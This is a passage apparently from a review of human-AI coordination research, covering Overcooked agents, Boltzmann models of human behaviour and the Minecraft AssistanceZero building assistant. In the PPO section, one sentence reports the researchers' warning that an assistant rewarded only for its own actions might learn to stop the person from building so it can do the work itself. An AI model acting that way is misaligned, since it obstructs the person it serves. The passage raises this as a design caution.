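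The result in Distant Tomato was less clear. The new agent was the only one that added a tomato to a pot that already held tomatoes, and it ruined fewer soups. But its total score was no better than the other agents'. From one of the two starting positions it averaged 332 points, compared with 351 for fictitious co-play, and scores varied widely between games. By then the researchers had told people to score as highly as possible, and those who cooked onions gained nothing from a partner who could also handle tomatoes. That ability made a large difference with a scripted partner that only fetched tomatoes. The new agent scored 278 with it, and no other agent scored above 24.

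People preferred the new agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked another agent above it. This is odd because participants there complained most about being blocked, and Yu and colleagues report that only the new agent could move out of the way. With 12 people per kitchen, one or two people's rankings can change the order.

### Working out what kind of partner this is

More recent agents try to identify the partner's style during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents one called TALENTS. A neural network learns from recordings of simulated agents to compress a stretch of play into a code, and the program sorts these codes into clusters, each of which stands for a strategy. The agent learns a suitable response to each. During a live game it predicts the partner's next action under every strategy c, then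 updates the weight w on each one:

w̃(c) ∝ w(c) · exp(η · log P(a | c))

w(c) = (1 − α) · w̃(c) + α / K

Here a is the action the partner took, K is the number of strategies, and η sets the speed of learning. When η is 1, the first line is Bayes' rule applied to the partner's strategy instead of their goal. The second line gives a little weight back to every strategy, in case the partner switches strategies.

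Suppose there are two strategies, α is 0.05, η is 1, and each action is three times as likely under the strategy the partner is following. If the partner switches after ten actions, an agent using Bayes' rule alone needs ten more actions to return to even odds. With the second line, the agent favours the new strategy after three. In simulated games where the partner changed strategy halfway through, a version of the agent without the second line failed to detect the change and scored lower afterwards.

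The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent that had trained directly with a varied population. This version of Overcooked had two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for quick delivery. Judging by the degrees of freedom, about 86 people counted towards the scores and 64 towards the ratings after the researchers removed inactive players and careless survey answers. TALENTS, which was trained without human data, scored significantly higher than the other two agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). People also rated it higher than the population-trained agent for teamwork (p = 0.02) and trust (p = 0.04), but not higher than GAMMA.

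In simulation, however, the plain population-trained agent beat TALENTS in Forced Coordination, by 79 points to 57 in the closest matched comparison. The suggested reason is that neither cook can score alone in that layout, so an agent that spends much of its training with incompetent partners rarely earns any points to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues tested six agents with 73 live players. Each person played one 200-step game with each agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent that came first had also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires predicting what the partner will do. It had trained only in randomly generated kitchens, while the rivals that relied on varied partners had trained in the same kitchen they were tested in. Players also rated it the most adaptive. Zhang and colleagues used the original human recordings only to build a proxy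 for testing.

A simple classifier, trained on games with simulated partners at different stages of training, could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state. For live players, the estimate loosely matched how much Overcooked they said they had played. The agent's behaviour also changed with its simulated partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the nearer pot needed two more onions and the farther pot needed one. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot and left the last one to the partner, but with a poorly trained partner, it usually walked to the farther pot and finished that soup itself.

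Training with more varied partners does not automatically produce a better teammate. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of each training population disagreed about what to do in the same situation, with 0 meaning complete agreement. Their own population scored 0.30 across the five kitchens. The most varied population scored 0.43, but the agent trained with it did worse with people than theirs did. That population came from CoMeDi, a method that favours partners that score badly with one another so that they develop different habits, with a safeguard against partners that simply sabotage strangers. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, tested it in a live study where 25 paid participants each played 20 games with four agents in two kitchens. Eight users also played with a human expert, to see what a very good partner could achieve.

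### Blocking the usual route

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found a more efficient way to produce partners with different habits. During training, a simulated partner loses points for coming close to some chosen state of the game, such as standing on a particular square. It still has to deliver soup, so it finds another sensible but less than optimal way to do it. Changing the penalised state produces a different habit. The program gradually stops choosing states that the job requires, such as picking up a plate, because a partner that avoids them can't deliver soup.

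The agent spends half its training with partners of this kind and half with copies of itself, and it needs both. It scored 168 in simulated Counter Circuit games with separately trained versions of itself. The score fell to 38 when the blocked partners were left out of training, and to 69 when the copies were left out.

Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, with seven agents in all five kitchens. They didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the order was balanced. The new agent had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best rating for coordination. Kang and colleagues give the live scores only as charts. They used no human data in training, but they tuned the size of the penalty and the number of penalised states separately for each kitchen. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, tested their agent in kitchens that were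 new to it.

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers' own method scores best, but the researchers also trained the rival methods, and the amount and quality of training can affect scores more than the choice of method. When Yu and colleagues retrained existing methods for their study, fictitious co-play scored 161 with the human proxy in Coordination Ring. The best published results for any method had been 93 and 107, depending on the starting position. The four methods they compared all scored between 142 and 164. Zhang and colleagues did not include state blocking or TALENTS in their live study, so no study has yet compared the newest agents with the same players.

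Speed also complicates comparisons. The game in the TALENTS study ran at ten steps a second. A program can act at every step, but the people in the study managed three or four actions a second. A fast agent can therefore score well by doing most of the work itself. Yu and colleagues slowed their agents down after earlier players said they felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could contribute little. The TALENTS study also limited how often its agents could act. Without such limits, scores partly measure how well the agent cooks alone.

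### Two people and an agent

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, eliminated the speed advantage by making the game wait until everyone had chosen a move. They also doubt that partner diversity is enough, especially in larger teams. In their Pipeline kitchen, a chain of cooks has to pass ingredients along before anyone earns a point, and agents that learn only from points may never learn to do this.

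Their method, influence-based team steering, therefore adds two rewards during training. The first is for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up with a useful one. If a teammate has a 20 per cent chance of making a useful move in the next few steps, and passing them an onion raises that to 50 per cent, the reward for passing is 0.3. The second applies later, when the final agent is learning to play with the resulting teams, and is for actions that make the current game look more like those of the teams that scored best. The agent thus learns both to adapt to its partners and to steer them towards ways of working that have succeeded before.

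Thirty people took part. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Everyone played in three kitchens with three agents: the new one, GAMMA, and one trained with a population chosen for its variety. Nobody was allowed to talk. As in the other recent studies, the agents had learned without human data.

With one human player, the new agent was significantly better only in Pipeline, where it averaged 251 points, compared with 217 for the population-trained agent (p = 0.039) and 174 for GAMMA (p = 0.0039). For ten people, 0.0039 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided version of the test can give after the researchers' correction, so all ten must have scored higher with the new agent than with GAMMA. With two human players, the new agent was significantly better only in the three-player version of Forced Coordination, with 479 points compared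 with 435 and 423 for the other two agents (p = 0.035 for both). Four of the 12 comparisons were therefore significant, but the researchers corrected only for the two comparisons within each kitchen.

In the three-player games, participants rated their human teammate as well as the agents. They trusted the human more than any of the agents, including the one that had helped them score the most.

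## Predicting Overcooked players with and without consistent habits

None of the agents that played Overcooked with live people assumed a noisy-rational partner, so those studies don't show how well the Boltzmann model describes people in this game. Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model directly by measuring how well it predicted each player's next action in recordings of human pairs that Carroll and colleagues had collected. They expected it to do badly because people have habits, which the ordinary Boltzmann model can't learn.

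### Why the ordinary model cannot learn a habit

The trajectory formula gives a probability to everything a person does in a game, from the first step to the last. Conditioning on the game so far turns it into a prediction of the next action, and the past then cancels out:

P(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) = π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the single noisy policy that generates the distribution of trajectories. Earlier actions affect the prediction only through the current state.

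Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this with a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C, worth 4, 5 and 1. At β = 1, the model gives B a 72 per cent probability. If the commuter takes A four days in a row, the model still gives B 72 per cent on the fifth day. It treats each choice of A as an independent mistake, even though it gives four such mistakes in a row a probability of only 0.5 per cent.

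The example assumes that the assistant already knows how much the commuter values each route. An assistant that didn't know this could infer that she likes route A, much as a robot arm infers that its user wants the mug. In Overcooked the reward is known, so the assistant can't explain a player's choices by inferring a different preference.

### Giving probabilities to whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is the Boltzmann policy distribution. It applies the exponential formula to policies instead of trajectories:

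P(π) ∝ μ(π) · exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π, and μ(π) is the policy's weight before accounting for reward. In effect, the person draws a policy once and sticks to it. Each action is therefore evidence about the policy, and using Bayes' rule to update on that evidence improves predictions.

Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and they are equally good. A policy is then a single number, the share of days on which the person takes A. All policies earn the same, so only μ matters. Let μ be a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. This amounts to assuming that most people nearly always take the same route, without knowing which. The predicted chance of A is then

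(0.2 + days on A) / (0.4 + days observed)

The predicted probability of A starts at 0.5, rises to 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86, after one day on route A, and reaches 4.2/4.4, or about 0.95, after four. The ordinary model's prediction stays at 0.5 throughout. If the person takes B on the fifth day, the prediction for A drops to 0.78. With a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), four days on A would raise the prediction only to 0.83. For the commuter with three routes, Laidlaw and Dragan's prediction for A is 73 per cent, which is what a flat prior gives.

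The same change affects goal inference. Suppose one of the two routes is worth 1 more than the other to the commuter, and the assistant doesn't know which. With β = 1, the ordinary model multiplies the odds that A is better by 2.7 for every day she takes it, so four days raise them to 55 to 1. Under the policy version, with the Beta(0.2, 0.2) prior and J as the average reward per day, the first day raises the odds to 2 to 1 and four days raise them to only 2.5 to 1. More days can never raise them above 2.7 to 1, because a person with a habit would have repeated either route. A user who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way would be much less likely to mislead an assistant that reasoned this way. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward learning, but they left that for later work.

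### Approximating the distribution

An Overcooked policy has to specify probabilities for six actions in every possible situation, so nobody can list all the policies and weigh them. Laidlaw and Dragan instead trained a neural network that takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, z, and outputs action probabilities. Each z gives a complete policy, and drawing z at random gives a distribution over policies. Training maximises the average of

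β · J(π) − d(π)

where d is the score from a second network that learns to tell these policies apart from ones drawn from μ. The first term favours policies that deliver soup. The second keeps the policies varied, since a network that always produced the same skilled cook would be easy to spot. For μ they used the six-action counterpart of Beta(0.2, 0.2), applied separately in each state. None of this requires human data, only the game and its reward.

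To make predictions during play, they sampled 50,000 policies, had each one play a game, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next action from the game so far. They also tried estimating z explicitly, but this was slower and less accurate.

In an early test, simulated people carried apples around an obstacle. Some always went the same way, and others chose a side at random each time. The policy version predicted even the random ones better than the ordinary model did, because it learned that they never turned back halfway, whereas the ordinary model still treated turning back as possible.

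### Three minutes of real play

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the models on real players in three kitchens: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. They scored each model by cross-entropy. Assigning equal probability to all six actions scores 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6. Neither the ordinary Boltzmann model nor a self-play agent did better than this in any kitchen.

The policy version predicted players almost as well as a behaviour-cloned model in all three. The clone had trained on other people's games in the same kitchen, whereas the policy version had seen no human play except the current game, which lasted about three minutes. A network that learned from scratch during the game generally did worse than either, so the prior accounted for part of the policy version's accuracy.

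Some players also showed signs of real habits. For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan give an example of a player who returned to the same situation several times and made the same poor move each time. The policy version began to predict that move, while the ordinary model kept predicting a different one. These are selected examples, but a prior that favors consistent behavior also predicted better than a flat one in every kitchen, which is further evidence of habits.

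### Most of the actions are pauses

The headline result depends heavily on how often players do nothing. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, put the share of "wait" actions in these recordings at roughly 40 to 65 per cent. They attribute this to the game's pace, which is too fast for people to do something useful at every step.

Accounting for how often a player waits improves the score a lot, even without any information about the player's goal. If a player waits 55 per cent of the time, a model that always gives waiting a probability of 55 per cent and every other action 9 per cent will score 1.41, well below the 1.79 for guessing. The Boltzmann model can't do this when another action is worth more than waiting, because its formula then makes waiting less likely than that action, and therefore less than 50 per cent likely, at any β.

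In their appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan tested a version of their model that had no information about reward and assumed only that people follow some consistent policy. At first it seemed to rival both the clone and the full policy version. When they removed the waits from the data, it predicted poorly, which shows that it had mostly been learning that people wait. The ordinary Boltzmann model improved without the waits but still trailed the clone and the full policy version. The comparison without waits is therefore better evidence that the ordinary model fails to capture something besides pauses.

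Yang and colleagues' fits to recordings of real players help separate the two problems. They built simulated cooks that plan their next job and walk to it, with Boltzmann noise in both the choice of job and the movement. Two of these cooks had almost the same amount of noise, but one waited 45 per cent of the time and the other 4 per cent. The first paused roughly as often as the real players, yet its cross-entropy of 1.81 was only about as good as guessing. The second had a cross-entropy of 3.19, so getting the pauses wrong can make a model far worse than guessing.

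It is less clear that individual habits explain what remains. The behaviour-cloned model has no memory of the player either. It uses only the current state, yet it matched the policy version overall and was slightly more accurate once the waits were removed. A model can apparently predict well from what people in general tend to do, without learning anything about the individual player. Nobody in this study tested a clone with memory of the player, which would have shown how much individual habits add.

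Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the right reward from behaviour either. That seems too strong for pauses. Inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. If a model assigns waiting the same low probability whichever soup the player wants, the error cancels out in Bayes' rule, though errors about repeated poor moves don't. The cancellation may partly explain why a crude user model was good enough for robot arms, whose users also rest the joystick.

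### Partners built on each model

Laidlaw and Dragan then trained one assistant to play with the ordinary Boltzmann model of a person, and another to play with a new policy drawn from the policy distribution in every game. They compared these with a self-play agent, a clone, and an agent that they trained with a cloned player, following the method of Carroll and colleagues.

The test partner was a human proxy, cloned from recordings that the assistants had not trained on. Each assistant played 1,000 games with it from each starting position. Assistants based on the Boltzmann model tended to do poorly. Those based on the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens and approached the performance of the agent trained with a clone, although they fell short of it in some cases, such as Forced Coordination. That agent had an advantage because the test partner was also a clone.

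If the policy version helps because it adapts to the person, an assistant that remembers its partner's actions should do better than one that doesn't. Laidlaw and Dragan trained both kinds, and they performed about the same. The assistant with memory was hard to train. After their first attempt failed, they gave it a summary of the game from a network that had already learned to predict partners, and doubled the number of training rounds. They suspect that the result is due to this difficulty rather than to partners giving the assistant nothing to adapt to.

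The use of a proxy is another possible explanation. If half of the recorded players always walk clockwise and the other half anticlockwise, a clone trained on all of them will choose a direction at random each time. The clone has fewer habits than any of those players, so a partner with memory has less to learn. Memory might have helped more in a test with live players.

The result is weak evidence that adaptation caused the improvement. An assistant without memory that trains with a new policy in every game is much like the agents from varied populations that did well with live players. The policy distribution may have helped just by supplying a wide range of reasonably competent partners.

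### Random errors or wrong expectations

An assistant based on the Boltzmann model can fail because people's errors aren't random, or because the model overestimates their ability. Laidlaw and Dragan didn't separate these causes in their tests. Instead of fitting β to people, they set it to 10, the lowest value at which the modelled player still earned a reasonable number of points. A game has hundreds of steps, so there are far more aimless ways to play than useful ones, and at a low β the aimless ones dominate. An assistant that trains with the β = 10 player learns to rely on a partner who is quicker and more capable than most people.

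Laidlaw and Dragan also used one network for both cooks, so each cook's behaviour suits a teammate who follows the same policy, much as in self-play. This is unrealistic, because the people in the recordings could not be sure that their partners would play the same way they did.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) kept the noise assumption but dropped the fixed β. Its agent, Albatross, first learns how noisy-rational cooks play at every level of β, assuming that weak players expect equally weak teammates. It then learns the best response to each level. During a game, it estimates β from its partner's actions, usually within 20 to 30 steps. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, it leaves a finished soup to a partner who seems capable and starts on the next one, but fetches a dish and serves the soup itself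 if the partner seems to be acting at random.

With a human proxy, Albatross outscored every rival in all five standard kitchens except Forced Coordination. On average it scored 37.6 per cent more than PECAN, the best earlier method. When Mahlau and colleagues set the estimate of the partner's rationality, β, by hand in Counter Circuit, small errors made little difference, but a large overestimate lowered the score significantly.

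Albatross also coped with scripted partners whose errors were systematic. In Coordination Ring, it scored 144 with a partner that left onions all over the kitchen, while the best of its four rivals scored 124. But with a partner in Asymmetric Advantages that only put onions in pots, it scored 343, compared with 377 for hidden-utility self-play, which trains with partners that have odd preferences.

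These results suggest that the Boltzmann partner did badly in Laidlaw and Dragan's test in good part because it overestimated people. An assistant can apparently work with someone who makes systematic errors as long as its model of them reflects how little they help. But Albatross also searches ahead during training, and nobody has compared it with the earlier Boltzmann partner under the same conditions. The results also concern teamwork rather than prediction. Albatross learns a single number about its partner, which can't capture which way round the counter they like to walk.

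### Starting from optimal play

Yang and colleagues kept a different part of the noisy-rational assumption, that people are closer to optimal than to random. They trained a self-play agent on a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens, then used its network as the starting point for behaviour cloning. The network can already cook soup, so the human data is needed only to train it on how people differ from a good player.

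All the users in this study were simulated, including those who supplied the "human" data, which consisted of about 32,000 actions from 40 kitchens. A clone trained from scratch on this data delivered no soup in any of five new kitchens when paired with itself. A clone that started from the self-play agent delivered soup, and its scores were much closer to the simulated users' scores.

The two kinds of clone predicted about equally well. The one trained from scratch had a cross-entropy of 1.60. The ones that started from optimal play had 1.70 when Yang and colleagues let all the network's layers change and 1.61 when they let only the last layer change. The clone trained from scratch got its score by predicting too many waits. This is another reason for caution about the prediction results in the recorded games, since two models can have the same cross-entropy even when only one of them can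 do the task.

Yang and colleagues then trained assistants with each clone. The assistants trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated user in almost all of the five kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. The assistant trained with the clone that was built from scratch did worse than the one trained by plain self-play, so assuming that people are optimal can work better than learning a user model if the learned model is poor enough. The self-play assistant often forced its partner to change course, while the assistants trained with improved clones kept out of the way.

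The simulated user in the main experiments was a competent planner that paused at random half the time. It had no consistent habits, so it suited a method that starts from optimal play. Yang and colleagues report similar results from early trials with two noisier users, but their errors were also random.

### Adaptive partners and live players

No published study appears to have tested a partner based on the Boltzmann policy distribution with live players. The closest evidence that adapting to an individual player helps comes from agents built in other ways.

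TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, works out its partner's strategy during the game. GAMMA, a competing agent, generates training partners in much the same way but doesn't group them by strategy or identify its current partner's strategy. TALENTS scored higher than GAMMA with live players, which is fairly good evidence that identifying the partner's strategy helps, although the two agents also differed in training.

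In *CooT*, each of the 36 participants played eight consecutive rounds with each agent, which gave an adaptive partner more time to learn than a single three-minute game. Half of the participants chose the adaptive agent as their favourite of the four, twice the share expected by chance, and many said it coordinated better as the rounds went on. Some of that improvement may have come from the participants, who also had eight rounds to learn the agent's habits.

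## A Minecraft building assistant

In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person builds a house from blocks while an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The Overcooked agents knew how their team scored points, and most of the robot arms chose between a few objects, but this game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The assistant therefore can't keep a list of goals with a probability for each, as the robot arms did.

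The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each position holds one of ten block types, counting air. At every step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Because a player chooses both the position and the type of block, there are over 20,000 possible actions, though few are legal at any one moment. The plans are houses that people designed in an earlier Minecraft project, some of them scaled down to fit. The reward for each step is

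R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where θ is the finished house, s and s′ are the site before and after the step, and d counts the blocks that someone still has to place or break. A correct action earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point. Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the plan. If the person digs the outline of a foundation, for example, the assistant can dig out the middle. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

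### Predicting the house and the builder

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. The resulting assistant contributed nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to stop placing or breaking blocks. Its reward also depended on what the person did, so it struggled to learn which of its own actions had helped. The best modified version, which rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and gave extra credit for choosing the right type of block, built 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

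The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from decision. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, a method of looking ahead through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the rules of the game and a way to determine who won. The Minecraft assistant cannot directly observe what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so its network predicts both. One output gives the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house, and another gives the probability of each action the person might take next. Two more outputs, carried over from AlphaZero, suggest promising actions and estimate future reward.

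To choose an action, the search simulates taking it, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and works out the resulting state of the site. It scores the step by averaging the reward over the predicted house, then continues from the new state. If the network gives an empty position a 70 per cent chance of being stone in the finished house and a 30 per cent chance of staying empty, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance of stone were 40 per cent, placing it would lose 0.2 points on average, and waiting would be better. The network also updates its prediction of the house after each simulated human action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by watching. Hindsight optimisation, the method behind the robot arms, does not account for this learning.

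Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,000 houses it had not trained on, replacing the person with a behaviour-cloned model, which is trained to imitate human players. Alone, this simulated user completed 71 per cent of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 80 per cent, and the user placed or broke only 158 blocks. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house itself. Turning off the search during the test made no difference, so by then the network had learned what it could from the search.

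Memory made a large difference in a separate comparison. The assistant built 25 per cent of the house with its memory layers, but without them it made slightly more wrong changes than right ones. Memory had not improved the assistant in Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked tests, but Overcooked had no hidden goal, whereas in Minecraft the person's earlier actions are the main evidence about the house.

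### Eight simulated builders

Training an assistant this way involves a simulated user, so the researchers had to decide how that user should behave. They compared eight user models.

Two of the user models learned to build houses alone by maximising reward, one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO. The PPO model also received an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its choices random. For a single choice, the policy that maximises reward plus c times entropy follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, with β = 1/c, so the PPO model approximates a noisy-rational user. Laidlaw and colleagues set c to 0.03 and report no attempt to fit it to people.

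The next three models were trained by behaviour cloning on 18 recorded building sessions by five people, one of whom had never played Minecraft. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. One model was trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on all 18. The last three models combined each of these clones with planning, using a method called piKL.

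The table gives four results for each model. The first is its cross-entropy on people building alone. The next two are how much of the house it completed by itself in three and ten minutes. The last, from the paper's appendix, is the median number of blocks that simulated users had to place or break when working with an assistant trained on that model. Without an assistant, the median was 241.

| User model | Cross-entropy | Built after 3 min | Built after 10 min | Users' actions with its assistant |
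|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly noisy-rational) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 212 |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 8% | 30% | 204 |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 10% | 40% | 190 |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 201 |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 25% | 66% | 181 |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 26% | 74% | 176 |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 182 |
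| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | – |

The noisy-rational PPO model predicted people's actions worse than guessing at random would. It scored 12.23 (lower is better), while a model that gave all 20,000 actions equal probability would score 9.9, the natural logarithm of 20,000. AlphaZero's score of 6.85 is equivalent to guessing among about 940 equally likely actions, and the best clone's 1.89 to guessing among six or seven.

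This result does not show the best a noisy-rational model could do. A noisy-rational model with β at zero would score 9.9 or better, so the PPO model was far too confident. It also built far too quickly, completing 79 per cent of the house in the time people took to complete 25 per cent. As in the Overcooked tests, systematic errors and an overestimate of people's ability could each explain the failure.

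The Minecraft clones provide some evidence that a clone predicts better when it can remember what the player has done, a question the Overcooked predictions left open. Removing the memory layers from the best clone raised its cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.13, and hiding the player's previous action raised it to 2.40. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets one model predict players of different skill. But some of the gain may come from keeping track of an unfinished job, since someone who has just placed three blocks in a row will probably place a fourth.

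### Why the most accurate model was not chosen

The clone trained on all the sessions had the lowest cross-entropy, but after ten minutes it had completed only 41 per cent of the house, about half as much as people had. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. A small mistake puts the clone in a situation slightly unlike those in its recordings, where it predicts less well and makes another mistake. Cross-entropy doesn't measure this effect, because it scores one prediction at a time in situations that real people reached. During training, however, the simulated user has to build for up to 1,500 steps, and an assistant that practises with a slow, error-prone builder may learn to help that kind of builder rather than real people.

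The piKL method is meant to correct this. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed it for games in which clones of strong players play worse than the players themselves. The modelled player maximises reward but pays a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from what the clone would do. For a single choice, the solution is

P(a) ∝ P_clone(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

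This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, multiplied by the clone's prediction. It reduces to the ordinary noisy-rational model if the clone gives every action the same probability, and to the clone's prediction alone if λ is very large.

Suppose a clone gives a builder a 60 per cent chance of waiting, a 30 per cent chance of placing the right block and a 10 per cent chance of placing a wrong one, and that these actions are worth 0, 1 and −1. With λ = 2, the combined model changes the probabilities to 52, 43 and 5 per cent. It makes fewer mistakes than the clone and works faster, but its most likely action is still waiting. An ordinary Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ = 0.5 gives 31, 51 and 19 per cent. As with the pauses in Overcooked, no positive β would make waiting the most likely action.

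The Minecraft version makes a similar trade-off with a tree search that starts from the clone's predictions. A setting called c_PUCT controls how closely the search follows the clone. At 50, the model had a cross-entropy of 1.91 and completed 65 per cent of the house in ten minutes. At 10, it completed 82 per cent, but its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. The researchers chose 30, accepting slightly less accurate predictions (a cross-entropy of 1.98) for a simulated user that completed 75 per cent, close to the 80 per cent that people completed.

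Jacob and colleagues found that search made chess and Go models much stronger and also slightly better at predicting human moves. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent for professional Go players. In Minecraft, by contrast, planning made predictions slightly worse, particularly for people who had a helper, for whom cross-entropy rose from 1.99 to 2.20. This may be partly because the planner assumes that the helper will do nothing, whereas a real person can leave some of the work to a good helper.

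### Testing each assistant with the other models

The researchers trained one assistant on each of the eight models, then tested every assistant with all eight models acting as users, on 100 houses per pair. The last column of the table gives each assistant's median across these users. Assistants trained on the piKL models reduced users' work the most, and the two trained on reward-based models reduced it the least. The share of the house completed varied much less, with medians from 84 to 89 per cent.

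The assistant trained on the noisy-rational model still helped a little. With the piKL user based on all the sessions, it reduced the user's actions from 250 to 230 and raised the share of the house completed from 91 to 93 per cent. The assistant trained on that piKL model reduced the same user's actions to 183. Training on the wrong user model removed most of the possible benefit in this test, but the assistant was still better than no assistant, unlike in the mirrored-joystick example.

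One possible reason is that this assistant got little practice at inference. Its training partner built most of the house within three minutes, leaving little to do once the plan became clear. When the researchers used this fast builder as the test user, it placed and broke more blocks with every assistant than it did alone, even with the assistant trained to help it. It needed 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with an assistant, probably because it had to undo some of the assistant's work.

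The advantage of piKL over plain cloning depended on the test user. With the three cloned users, the assistant trained on the best clone and the one trained on the matching piKL model both left the user with about 162 actions on average. With the three piKL users, the average was 205 for the assistant trained on the best clone and 182 for the one trained on the matching piKL model. So piKL's lead came mainly from tests with piKL users, a circularity that affects many tests with human proxies. Differences between individual pairs can also be due to chance. The margins of error were 3 or 4 actions in the tests with 1,000 houses, so they would be roughly 10 to 13 with 100 houses. The case for piKL therefore depends largely on the assumption that real people are more like the piKL users than the clones, which is supported by how fast real people build.

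### Sixteen people and their houses

For the live study, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained on the piKL model of all the sessions. They compared it with an imitation-trained assistant, built in a way that resembled the early stages of chatbot training. They first trained that assistant to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, using 10,000 games played by the best clone, and then to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions. In simulation, the imitation-trained assistant saved the user about 4 of 245 actions, while the AssistanceZero assistant saved 66.

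Sixteen people took part, each with a different house that none of the assistants had seen. Each person built their house five times, first for practice without help and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human helper who couldn't see the plan either. The order varied so that each condition came equally often in each position. The researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed.

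Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The human expert averaged 4.0, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant 1.7. The 90 per cent margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the difference between the two AI assistants is clear even in a small study. The AssistanceZero assistant's average was a little over halfway from the imitation-trained assistant's to the expert's.

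Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone (p < 0.05). The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a chart. The test was one-sided, so it checked only for a reduction, and weaker evidence was enough to reach that p-value than in a two-sided test. The block count also excludes time spent walking around, watching the assistant or waiting for it.

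Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one game it built the stone walls one block too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it began breaking the others. It had learned from many houses that the top of a wall is usually level, so one broken block was evidence about the whole row. An assistant that treated each block separately would have needed a correction for each one.

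The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline. It learned how to help from only nine sessions with one expert, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings. It also received no reward for completing the house and did not practise with a simulated user who responded to its actions. Its failure shows that a small amount of imitation is not enough for this task, but more recordings might have narrowed the gap.

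No participant used an assistant trained on the noisy-rational model or on a plain clone. The two AI assistants in the live study were trained by entirely different methods, so the ratings show that an assistance game can produce an assistant that helps people, but not how much the choice of user model contributed. The simulated tests suggest that the choice mattered a good deal. A direct check would give the same participants an assistant trained on a noisy-rational builder, preferably one slowed to human speed.

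The nearest live comparison of piKL with plain cloning comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a piKL model of human players, varying λ to represent different levels of skill, and trained a partner to play with it. Expert players scored better with this partner than with one trained on a plain clone. But Hu and colleagues also kept the partner's own play close to human habits and let it search during the game, so the user model was only one of several differences.

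### Later work on assistance games

No published study appears to have repeated the Minecraft experiment with live people and different user models. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source assistant that follows the AssistanceZero design and retrains on recordings of its users' games. Gensyn has not reported a controlled test of it. With enough recordings, a project like this could replace the user model cloned from five people with one based on far more players.

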